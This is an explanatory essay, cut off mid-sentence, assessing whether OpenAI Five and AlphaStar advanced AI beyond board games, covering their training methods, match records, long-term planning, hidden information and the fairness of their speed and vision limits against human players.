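# Whether OpenAI Five and AlphaStar Showed Progress Beyond Board Games

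## What did OpenAI Five and AlphaStar achieve?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are AI systems that learned to play competitive video games at a professional level. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, a game between teams of five. Google's DeepMind built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, which is usually played one-on-one. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions. That October, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II's online ladder.

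Computers had already beaten champions at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. The dispute is over whether the 2019 results showed anything that those wins had not. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, unlike in chess and Go, players see only part of the position, act simultaneously instead of taking turns, and make thousands of small decisions in a single game. Both developers argued that a system that could handle these conditions was closer to handling problems outside games. Sceptics replied that a system might win without really handling them, for instance by acting faster and more precisely than humans can, or by playing under rules that favour it.

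### The two games

In Dota 2, each team defends a base in one corner of a square map, and the game ends when a team destroys the ancient, a large structure inside the enemy base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Weak computer-controlled fighters, called creeps, constantly march out of both bases. Killing them earns gold, which buys equipment that makes a hero stronger. A hero who struggles against one creep in the opening minutes can later kill several at once. A team therefore has to keep choosing between gathering gold for later and fighting for territory now, over a game of about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the area near its own heroes and buildings, and fog covers the rest of the map.

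Before play starts, the teams pick their heroes. The full game had 117 heroes at the time, but OpenAI Five played with a pool of 17. Heroes' abilities combine in complicated ways, so a bad selection can make a loss almost certain.

A StarCraft II player runs an economy and commands an army. Each side picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), whose units and buildings differ so much that professionals tend to specialise in one race. The player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed to train soldiers and more workers and to put up more buildings. A player who loses every building loses the game. AlphaStar's games took around ten minutes, though some StarCraft II games last an hour. Fog hides the opponent here too, so players have to send scouts to see what the other side is building, because an army that works well against one enemy force may be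 useless against another.

Speed matters in both games, but in different ways. A StarCraft II player may have to direct hundreds of units with one mouse and keyboard, and professionals issue more than 300 commands a minute. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) explains that a player with the smaller army can often win a battle by controlling each unit more precisely. Simple programs have long been able to do this in ways no human can. A Dota 2 player controls a single hero, and dexterity is usually a matter of reaction time. Both developers put some limits on their systems' speed, but the main complaint about AlphaStar's first matches was that its limits were insufficient.

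### How the systems learned

Both systems learned mainly by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Each system had a policy, a function that chooses an action based on what the system has observed. The policy was a neural network with well over a hundred million adjustable numbers. The training program ran an enormous number of games and, after each batch, adjusted those numbers slightly to make actions that had led to reward more likely.

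No human could supply that many games, so the opponents came from self-play, in which a system plays against current or earlier copies of itself. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI Five play its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. It started from random settings. OpenAI (2018) reported that its heroes wandered aimlessly around the map in the first games, collected gold in recognisable ways after some hours, and followed basic human strategies after some days. The system learned this without imitating human games, although fixed scripts handled a few tasks such as buying equipment.

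AlphaStar got a head start from imitation learning, which means training a system to predict and copy the actions in recorded human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used 971,000 recordings from players in the top 22%. Reinforcement learning began only after this stage, in a league where some agents trained to beat everyone and others trained to find the first group's weaknesses.

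The team also tested the imitation-only version on the public ladder, which shows roughly how much each stage contributed. That version already ranked above 84% of human players, with an average rating of 3,699, while the finished agents averaged about 6,050. Copying people thus produced a good amateur, and the league games raised it to the top league. Even in those games, the agents were rewarded for following human strategies and penalized for straying far from human play, so the common label "self-taught" fits OpenAI Five much better than AlphaStar.

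### The Dota 2 record

By June 2018 OpenAI Five was beating amateur teams under heavily simplified rules. Its first serious public test came on 5 August, against five players who included well-known match commentators. Four had played professionally, and OpenAI (2018) put the human team in the 99.95th percentile of Dota players. OpenAI Five won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. For the third, the audience deliberately picked a bad lineup of heroes for it. The network's estimated chance of winning before play began was 2.9%, and it lost.

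Within days, OpenAI Five faced stronger opponents. On 9 August it lost a private series to Team Secret, a leading professional team, by two games to one, according to the match list published by Berner and colleagues. Later that month it lost both its games at The International, the annual world championship, in Vancouver. The first was against paiN Gaming, one of the tournament's 18 teams, which had already been eliminated, and the second was against a group of Chinese star players. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) stressed that the system had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. The games lasted about 50 and 45 minutes. A third party had chosen the heroes this time, and OpenAI had just dropped a rule that favoured the system's aggressive style, though the company did not blame the rule change for the defeats.

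OpenAI kept training the same system, and its results improved. Between October 2018 and February 2019, it played the professional teams Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance in private. According to the match list, it won all ten games. On 13 April 2019, it played OG in front of an audience and won 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes.

OG were world champions because they had won The International the previous August, but in April they were not the best team on current form. The blogger Alex Irpan checked a ranking based on tournament results and found OG in about 11th place. Irpan did not think this mattered much. He argued that once a system plays at a semi-professional level, the rest is a matter of more training, and he saw no reason why OpenAI Five could not go on to beat Team Secret too. OG won The International again that August, which gives his view some support because it suggests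 that OG were better than their ranking. But his prediction about Team Secret was never tested. OpenAI retired the system from competition in April, and its list of major matches contains no second series against Team Secret, the one professional team that had beaten it over three games.

### The StarCraft II record

AlphaStar first played a professional, Dario Wünsch (TLO), on 12 December 2018 and won 5–0. TLO was a top professional with the Zerg race, but AlphaStar could then play only Protoss against Protoss, so he had to play Protoss, with which he was still a Grandmaster-level player. After another week of training, AlphaStar also won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), a Protoss specialist. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), placed MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players.

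Of these ten wins, those against MaNa are much stronger evidence because he, unlike the other player, was playing his usual race. All ten games took place on one map and were Protoss against Protoss, which is one of nine possible pairings because each player can choose among three races. Each game used a different agent from the league, so neither man could study an opponent and then face it again. MaNa won a live game on the day of the announcement, against a version of AlphaStar with a more restricted view of the map.

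In July 2019 Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced a second, broader test in *DeepMind Research on Ladder*. AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, where matchmaking pairs players of similar strength. Players could opt in but would not know when they were facing AlphaStar. It now played all three races, on four maps, with a human-like camera view and tighter limits on its speed. It did not learn from these games.

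Anonymity held for a while. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed three accounts that had all completed exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then spread the final version's games over several accounts. Those final games, 30 for each race, gave the published results:

| Race | Rating | Games won | Ranked players below it |
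|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% |

Because of the switching of accounts, Vinyals and colleagues could not simply read the ratings off the ladder. They calculated them from Blizzard's own model, in which a player rated r beats a player rated s with probability

P(win) ≈ Φ((r − s) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A lead of 568 points, for example, means winning about 84% of games. AlphaStar's rating is then the value of r that makes its actual wins and losses most likely. As a check, the team ran the same calculation on TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334, against an average of 6,336 on the ladder itself.

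With only thirty games, the standard error under this model is roughly 130 points for the Terran and Zerg ratings and somewhat more for the Protoss rating, so the gap between Protoss and Terran could be luck. The overall standing is more certain. Even if the Zerg agent's rating, the lowest of the three, were two standard errors lower, the agent would still be in about the top 0.5% of players.

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The European ladder had about 90,000 ranked players, so the top 0.2% was around 180 people. AlphaStar played at the level of that group, which included many professionals, but not above all of it. TLO's rating was slightly above the highest of AlphaStar's three ratings.

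### What the developers claimed

The claims of being first were mostly careful. OpenAI (2019) called its system the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game. This is true because it beat OG, who were the world champions whether or not they were the strongest team that month. Berner and colleagues made a stronger claim of "superhuman performance", but conceded that winning a single showmatch does not prove a broad understanding of what human players can come up with, so they opened the system to the public afterwards.

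In January 2019, DeepMind claimed that AlphaStar was the first AI to defeat a top professional StarCraft II player. Press coverage exaggerated this. In *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*, Stokel-Walker (2019) wrote that AI "now … has the better of us" at the game, but the same article quotes David Silver, who co-led the project, as saying only that an AI had defeated a professional player for the first time. In October, DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) instead described AlphaStar as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". AlphaStar had not beaten the best player in the world, and DeepMind did not claim that it had. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft AI at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Nature, in a news report reprinted by Scientific American, that AlphaStar was the strongest system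 yet for any StarCraft game but "not yet even close" to world champion level.

The two developers drew different lessons about what their results meant beyond the games. OpenAI had expected to need new ideas for planning over long stretches of time, but concluded that existing methods were enough at a much larger scale. Berner and colleagues guessed that the same approach would solve any continuous contest between two opposing sides, provided hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest can run in parallel. Most of the real world does not meet that condition, because nobody can rerun events at will. In April 2019, OpenAI itself described the amount of experience required as a limitation outside games and simulations.

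DeepMind emphasized the generality of its methods. Vinyals and colleagues compared StarCraft II with self-driving cars, robotics and personal assistants, all of which demand quick decisions on incomplete information, and concluded that general-purpose learning methods "may have a substantial effect on complex real-world problems". According to the paper's methods section, however, imitation learning works only where many human demonstrations exist, and the team needed knowledge of StarCraft to decide which features of human strategy the agents should follow. Neither developer had yet shown its game-playing system doing anything useful outside its game, though OpenAI had used the same training software to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. In June 2018 OpenAI had said it would ultimately judge its Dota system by "its application to real-world tasks".

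## Did they master hidden information and long-term planning?

The claim that these games are closer to real problems than chess or Go rests partly on their size. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames a second, or about 20,000 times in 45 minutes. Berner and colleagues compared this with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. AlphaStar observed the game every 370 milliseconds on average, so it made roughly 1,600 decisions in ten minutes. Each decision also has far more options than a move in a board game.

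| Game | Decisions per game | Options at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 80 | about 35 |
| Go | about 150 | about 250 |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |
| StarCraft II | about 1,600 | about 10^26 |

The StarCraft II figure is so large because one command has several parts. In the design Vinyals and colleagues describe, AlphaStar chooses one of several hundred types of action, which of its units will carry it out, a target, and when to look at the game again. A player with 50 units can choose a group of them in 2^50 ways, or about 10^15, before deciding what the group should do.

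These counts overstate the difficulty. Whether a soldier goes to one spot or the one beside it rarely matters, and most of OpenAI Five's decisions, made 0.133 seconds apart, continue what the hero was already doing. But the counts still explain why the method that won at chess and Go was of little use here.

### Why tree search did not carry over

Chess and Go programs choose moves by tree search. They play out possible moves from the current position, then the opponent's possible replies to each, and so on, and pick the move that leads to the best positions they find. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion in 2016, combined this search with neural networks.

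Looking two moves ahead means examining about 1,200 positions in chess and 62,500 in Go. For a Dota 2 hero with 8,000 available actions, it means examining 64 million, and those two steps cover about a quarter of a second. Fog of war also hides part of the position, so a program searching ahead would have to consider every army the opponent might have built.

OpenAI did use tree search for picking heroes, the one part of Dota 2 that resembles a board game. The teams take turns and see each other's picks, and a pool of 17 heroes allows only 4,900,896 pairs of teams. OpenAI computed the chance of winning for each pair in advance and searched through the possible picks.

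During a game, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both turned each observation directly into an action. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) remarks on AlphaStar's lack of search-based planning. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) showed in *AlphaStar Unplugged* that search is possible in StarCraft II by building agents with MuZero, a DeepMind method that searches using a learned model of the game. But if the 2019 systems planned at all, they did so inside the network, using an ability they had to learn in training.

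### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five's network was built around a long short-term memory (LSTM), a standard design that carries a list of numbers from each step to the next, so it can keep track of things no longer in view. Five copies of the network, each with its own memory, controlled the five heroes. The copies shared one policy and received nearly identical inputs, including a signal for which hero each copy controlled.

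A win comes after thousands of decisions, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. OpenAI's staff therefore wrote a list of intermediate rewards based on their knowledge of the game. A win earned 5 points, and destroying an enemy barracks earned 6. Heroes lost 1 point for dying and gained small amounts for gold and experience. The training program subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so one side's gain was the other's loss. It also shrank rewards as the game went on, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their points late.

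A further setting, called team spirit (τ), controlled how much the heroes shared. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, the hero who earned the point receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training because individual rewards made the basics easier to learn, but the goal was the team's success.

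The network also learned to estimate how much reward was still to come. When an action turned out better than this estimate, the training program made the action slightly more likely in similar situations. The estimate was essential for learning anything long-term because the program trained on game fragments of about 34 seconds. At the end of each fragment, it used the estimate in place of the rewards from the rest of the game.

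OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version, which made progress fast, and the other 20% against older versions, which guarded against forgetting. A system that trains only against its current version can lose the ability to beat strategies it no longer uses. OpenAI Five played more often against older versions that could still beat it than against those that no longer could.

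### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar also had an LSTM at its core, but it relied on human games, while OpenAI Five relied on hand-written rewards. DeepMind summarized the player's strategy in each of the 971,000 recordings as the first 20 units and buildings, plus a list of everything that appeared later. During imitation learning, the network usually received this summary as an extra input. It then trained on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.

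In the reinforcement learning stage, a win counted +1 and a loss −1, however long the game took. Only some games gave extra rewards for following human strategies, and each of those used a strategy summary drawn at random from the recordings. An agent's penalty depended on how far its choices differed from those of the imitation-only version.

Vinyals and colleagues explain the need for this human guidance with an example. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it handles them badly. Random variation will almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well, so an agent that learns only by trial and error will keep using ground units.

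Another weakness of self-play is that an agent can keep beating its latest opponent without improving overall. DeepMind illustrated this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock plays against copies of itself and learns to play paper. Against paper it learns scissors, and against scissors it goes back to rock. StarCraft II has a similar structure, because every type of army loses to some other type. Kai Arulkumaran, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, told Scientific American that league training made sense for a game in which no single strategy is best.

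The league had three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and at least half on earlier members of the league.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Once they succeeded or ran out of time, the training program saved a copy and reset them to the imitation stage.
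- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

Main agents met their hardest opponents most often. If a main agent beat an opponent with probability x, the chance of meeting that opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p set how strongly selection favoured hard opponents. With p = 1, an opponent the agent beat half the time came up five times as often as one it beat 90% of the time. Over 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 saved players.

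DeepMind tested these choices in smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. Main agents that trained without exploiters reached an internal rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by plain self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as main agents alone, but they forgot more. Their win rate against their toughest past opponent averaged 46%, compared with 71% for agents that also practised against earlier versions. In the full league, DeepMind counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

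### How far ahead OpenAI Five's training reached

Reinforcement learning usually gives distant rewards less weight. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues converted this factor into a horizon in game time:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the length of one step. With T = 0.133 seconds and γ = 0.9993, H is 0.133 / 0.0007 = 190 seconds, or about three minutes (the paper gives 180 seconds). A reward that far away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 12 minutes away counts for about 2%.

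To test whether looking further ahead helped, OpenAI took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Win rates against the starting agent rose with the horizon up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. Training could therefore connect actions with consequences several minutes later, which many researchers had doubted was possible with existing methods.

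This is good evidence of long-term learning, but Dota 2 may need less of it than a 45-minute game suggests. OpenAI later trained a second system from scratch, called Rerun, with a horizon that never exceeded six minutes. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, whose horizon had reached 14 minutes. The intermediate rewards also reduced the need for long-term learning, because a system that earns points for gold does not have to discover that gold collected in the fifth minute helps it win in the fortieth.

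OpenAI therefore ran a small experiment in which the agent's rewards depended only on whether it won or lost, with a horizon of about an hour. The agent reached 155 on OpenAI's skill scale, where random play scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. So it did learn real skills from the result alone. Its early game was weak, but it coordinated fights well towards the end, when the reward was near. It also learned much more slowly than an agent with the full list of rewards. A difference of 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games, so the remaining 99 points were a very large gap, and nobody has shown that more training on wins and losses would have closed it.

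OpenAI also looked for plans inside the network by training small add-on networks to read each hero's memory and predict which enemy buildings that hero would soon help to destroy. In the first game against OG, the predictions for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower, then fell to zero when human players chased them away. The add-ons did not alter the main network, so its memory already held information about what the heroes were likely to do next. A system that plans would hold such information, but so would one that reacts from moment to moment in predictable ways.

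### What AlphaStar owed to human strategy

DeepMind's test of human data gives a clearer answer about where AlphaStar's long-term strategy came from. These ratings come from the same one-map set-up:

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
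| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, meant for complete beginners, scores 418. Reinforcement learning without human data therefore produced a player weaker than that opponent. More surprisingly, when agents started from human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. It added more once DeepMind also kept the agents close to human strategies throughout training.

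The test ran for only 10^10 steps. Based on the processing speed that Vinyals and colleagues report, a main agent in the full league trained for nearly 20 times as many. A longer run without human data might have done much better, but DeepMind thought there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge, and nothing in AlphaStar's record suggests it could have found them alone. OpenAI Five trained without recordings of human games, but its designers had specified what was worth pursuing.

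### How well they handled hidden information

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*, the AlphaStar co-lead compared StarCraft II to chess with the other side of the board hidden. Scouts gather information but may also reveal their own player's plans. A good player must remember what the scouts saw, guess what has changed since, and decide when scouting again is worthwhile.

The published experiments provide less evidence about how the systems handled hidden information than about how they planned. OpenAI varied the horizon, the rewards and the number of heroes, but never how much of the map the system could see. Both systems also had help remembering. When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog, OpenAI Five's input kept the last observation of that hero, along with the time since the sighting. AlphaStar's input included snapshots of enemy buildings that its units had seen earlier.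 In later work, Mathieu and colleagues gave most of their StarCraft II agents no memory, which suggests that a program can play much of the game reasonably well from the current input.

During training, the part of AlphaStar's network that estimated the chance of winning received the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own. The part that chose actions received only AlphaStar's own, and DeepMind dropped the estimator for real matches, so AlphaStar could not see through the fog of war when it played people. But in a test against a fixed set of opponents, removing the opponent's observations from the estimator cut the average win rate from 82% to 22%. AlphaStar learned to act on partial information largely because its training used full information, which is available in a simulator but not in a negotiation or on a busy road. OpenAI Five learned without this aid, so it is the better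 example of learning under real uncertainty.

### Did AlphaStar reason about causes?

*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, made the most detailed case that AlphaStar lacked strategy. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, and "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Its author, a long-time viewer of StarCraft II, was impressed that reinforcement learning worked at all in such a large game, but thought AlphaStar only carried out a few sound opening plans with excellent unit control and hardly adapted them to its opponent.

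The critic's explanation was that AlphaStar could not think "if I did X then they could do Y". Y appeared in the league only when an agent happened to try it. Agents that did X then lost to it and changed. This works for common situations, but no developer could afford to cover as many strategies this way as human players do by thinking. The critic therefore expected AlphaStar to respond badly to strategies that had not appeared in its league and to struggle to choose a plan based on what its scouts found.

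Zerg players depend heavily on such choices, and according to the critic, AlphaStar's Zerg agents relied on predictable early attacks. The other agents therefore never practised against a Zerg opponent that played well late in the game. Zerg was AlphaStar's weakest race in the published ratings, which fits this account, though other explanations would fit too.

In one game described in the post, AlphaStar, playing Terran, surrounded its own new units with factories. Terran factories can fly away, but AlphaStar instead destroyed one and then began rebuilding it before the units could get out. Readers later traced the recording to the version DeepMind tested midway through training, so the final version may have made fewer such mistakes. Korzekwa, who watched recordings of suspected AlphaStar games from that summer, also saw it block itself into its own base and keep using tactics that were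 failing.

Some evidence counts against the charge that AlphaStar only repeated human plans. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft 2 Grandmaster level* describes a game in which AlphaStar left a gap in a wall of buildings and plugged it with a single unit. Human players do this routinely, so AlphaStar may have copied the technique without understanding what a wall is for. Diego Schwimer, a professional who advised DeepMind, said that AlphaStar's strategies were "entirely its own". DeepMind had also reported in January that, as training went on, the league gave up risky early attacks and began building more workers than usual. But the league could have produced all of this behavior by elimination, as the critic described.

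Commenters corrected the post's claim about scouting. AlphaStar did send scouts, and in one game it checked for a particular Zerg building, but it scouted much less well than it did other things. Another reply challenged the post's idea of causal reasoning. The commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Go network plays at a professional level even without tree search, including in positions it has never met, and asked what would count as reasoning if this did not. On this view, causal reasoning is one more kind of computation that training could find. The same commenter thought the real questions were how large a network would have to be and whether it could learn by copying people, which takes far fewer resources than trial and error.

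A newer AlphaStar soon won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, and the critic withdrew the suggestion that DeepMind had given up on beating the very best players. The criticism of AlphaStar's strategy still stood, and the one loss supported it. In that game, AlphaStar kept building units suited to stopping an early attack long after Serral had moved on to a stronger army.

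The post also predicted that known reinforcement learning architectures could never achieve genuine causal reasoning. Later AI systems are evidence against this. Developers built far larger networks, trained them to copy human text and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting systems now write complex software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Both tasks require working out what would follow if something were different. The critic could fairly answer that these systems have different architectures from AlphaStar's and often write out their reasoning in steps, which AlphaStar could not do. Still, size and copying mattered about as much as the commenter had guessed. None of this shows that AlphaStar itself reasoned about causes, and its games suggest that it did so poorly if at all.

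### Planning, or games that need less of it

Before DeepMind published the ladder results, Korzekwa concluded that either AI can plan over long periods, solve basic game theory problems, balance competing priorities and develop effective tactics, or some tasks that appear to require these abilities do not, "at least not at a high level".

The evidence for long-term planning in Dota 2 is mixed. OpenAI Five learned to act for results several minutes away, but a six-minute horizon and a good list of intermediate rewards were enough to play at the level of world champions.

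The agent trained without human data lost to the beginners' bot, which shows that StarCraft II requires long-term strategy. But human players had already worked out much of that strategy over years of competition, and AlphaStar learned it from recordings of their games before refining it in league training. A player with tested plans and excellent execution can beat almost everyone on the ladder and seldom needs to think of a new plan mid-game.

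## Were the matches fair tests against humans?

Human players need years of practice to execute well, but a computer can do it almost automatically. A win that depends on speed, a fuller view of the game or favourable rules is therefore weaker evidence of good decisions.

DeepMind expected complaints about AlphaStar's speed, and in its January announcement it reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It also reported an average delay of 350 milliseconds between observing and acting. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than its click rate, reaction time or view of the map.

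### Why average speed misleads

Human players press many keys that achieve nothing. When Korzekwa added pointless key presses in games against the built-in opponent, his average rose from 50 APM to 130, and he did about as well as before. DeepMind explained in a note added five days after the announcement that TLO's 678 APM came from rapid-fire hot keys and similar habits. It also conceded in the note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either man's.

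In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa acted faster, but AlphaStar made better use of its fastest actions. MaNa averaged 270 actions per minute (APM) and AlphaStar 180. In their fastest five seconds, MaNa reached 615 APM, or about 51 actions, and AlphaStar reached 495, or about 41. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, while killing MaNa's most vulnerable units first, lifting others off the ground to disable them, and steering its own army around dangerous spots.

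Korzekwa then checked whether humans ever fight at that speed. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, found 51 recordings of tournament games and analysed 15 of them, noting the players' fastest five-second stretches and several stretches of fighting in each. Professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside battle but usually peaked between 200 and 350 during it. He found nobody who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in battle once he excluded filler and orders to buildings. One player won a game with a combat peak of only 215. Against MaNa, AlphaStar never won with a combat peak much below 500, and it averaged over 400 for five seconds on 14 occasions.

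Korzekwa's method was rough. He judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he is not an expert on the game. His software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, a large error in a five-second window. But his choice of players should have made the humans look faster than typical professionals. AlphaStar's commands also contained no filler and never missed their target, so it would still have had an advantage at equal APM. His conclusion that speed substantially influenced the matches seems sound.

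Aleksi Pietikäinen argued in an essay published soon after the matches that AlphaStar won by superhuman execution. He said it had learned useless clicking from human recordings, so DeepMind had to set the speed limit high enough that this clicking would not use up the whole allowance. In battle, AlphaStar could then spend the allowance on useful commands. Vinyals said that the limit was 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, falling to 300 over a full minute, and that DeepMind had taken these values from human statistics. Whatever DeepMind's reasons were, this supports Pietikäinen's central point, because human statistics include useless clicks, and a computer that spends a human allowance on useful commands is faster than a human.

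Speed alone cannot explain the wins, though. Vinyals and colleagues point out that earlier StarCraft programs issued tens of thousands of actions a minute, and none had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur. AlphaStar must have done something else much better than those programs. But the games against MaNa cannot show how it would have fared at human speed.

### The revised speed limit

For the ladder games, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. This works out at 264 a minute, which sounds slower than a professional, but it is a different unit from the APM that the game displays. The game counts some commands more than once, and a repeated command adds to the game's figure without using up the limit. The difference shows in the game's own measurements from the ladder, where the peak is the rate that players exceeded only 0.1% of the time:

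| Race | AlphaStar average | Human average | AlphaStar peak | Human peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

AlphaStar was slower on every measure, but these human figures are inflated, as were the averages DeepMind published in January. The highest, for a Zerg player, was 4,199 actions per minute (APM), which nobody reaches by pressing keys one at a time. Korzekwa notes that holding down a single key can register as 6,000 APM.

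Recordings of suspected AlphaStar games on the ladder are better evidence. In the games Korzekwa looked at, the fastest peaks were about 380 APM and did not occur in battle. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. He co-authored the paper, so he was not neutral, but his view is consistent with the recordings. The speed complaint is therefore strong against the wins over TLO and MaNa but much weaker against the Grandmaster result.

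DeepMind also tested how the action limit affected learning, using the same one-map set-up as its league experiments. Lower limits made the agents significantly worse, so speed did matter, but surprisingly, higher limits also made them worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions focused on unit control and learned fewer strategies. If so, a loose limit harms the research as well as the fairness of the match, because training then rewards the skill that critics thought AlphaStar relied on.

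### Reaction times

OpenAI Five received the game in bundles of four frames, at 30 frames per second, and computed its response to each bundle while the next four frames ran. It therefore responded to an unexpected event five frames later if the event came in the last frame of a bundle, and eight frames later if it came in the first. Its reaction time ranged from 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217.

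OpenAI Five could respond to any new event within 267 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues compare its reaction time with about 250 milliseconds for a human in a controlled experiment, and add that people probably react more slowly during a game. In such experiments a person typically waits for one expected signal, whereas a Dota 2 player has to notice an enemy's spell among many other events, decide how to respond and move the mouse to the right place. OpenAI Five did not have to move a mouse.

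*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites the AI researcher Mike Cook, who watched the August 2018 matches. Cook liked the project overall, but thought that OpenAI Five interrupted spells and combined its heroes' most powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans. Irpan found the reactions more believable by the match against OG. He thought the system now looked like a player with very good mechanics, whose best moves would be extremely difficult for a human but not impossible. Neither man measured anything, and nobody has published an analysis of OpenAI Five like the one Korzekwa made of AlphaStar.

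AlphaStar had no clear advantage in reaction time on the ladder. It observed the game only every 370 milliseconds on average, and took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it observed. If the observations had been evenly spaced, AlphaStar would have taken an average of 185 milliseconds to notice an unexpected event and about 295 milliseconds to respond to it. The real gaps were uneven and sometimes lasted seconds, so its average response time was longer.

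### What the systems could see

The game sent each system lists of numbers describing every visible unit, such as its position and health, rather than an image of the screen.

A human StarCraft II player sees one part of the map in detail and has to move the camera to see another. In the ten games against TLO and MaNa, AlphaStar received details of everything not hidden by the fog of war at once. DeepMind argued that this hardly mattered, because an agent trained to use a camera became almost as strong on the company's internal leaderboard, with an estimated rating above 7,000. But that leaderboard ranked agents by their games against each other. The camera prototype lost to MaNa, though it had only half as much training as the agents that beat him. The final ladder version, with a camera and tighter limits on how fast it could act, reached no higher than 6,275 against people.

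Even the final version of AlphaStar kept some small advantages. It could select units anywhere on the map and pick targets outside the camera view more accurately than a person can. It also received facts that humans have to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. Within the camera view, however, it aimed less precisely than a human. TLO reported that when he attacked in several places at once, AlphaStar did not always notice everything. DeepMind's experiments confirmed that agents limited to a camera view performed worse than agents without that limit, so the restriction removed a real advantage.

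OpenAI never imposed such a restriction. At every step, each hero received about 16,000 values covering everything its team could see, including the exact distance to other units. A human has to click on a unit to read many of these values and judge distances by eye. Canaan and colleagues quote a Motherboard article that called this "basically cheating" and compared OpenAI Five to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy".

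Berner and colleagues gave two reasons for the design, both good ones for a research project. They wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computation. They also wrote that they did not believe the difference significantly biased the comparison with humans, but they offered no experiment to support this. DeepMind's result with the camera suggests that seeing everything at once does help.

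### A smaller game of Dota 2

OpenAI's result is most open to criticism over the rules. Both teams had to choose from the 17 heroes, out of 117, that OpenAI Five could play. OpenAI also removed four items that let a player control several units at once, because they would have been technically complicated to support. Scripts determined which items and abilities a hero acquired and in what order, and controlled the courier that delivers items. OpenAI believed the system would eventually have handled these tasks better than the scripts. Earlier versions had played under further restrictions, such as couriers that could not be killed, but OpenAI had dropped most of these by The International in August 2018.

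The smaller pool greatly reduces the number of possible games. If one team picks five heroes and the other picks five from those remaining, the number of line-ups is

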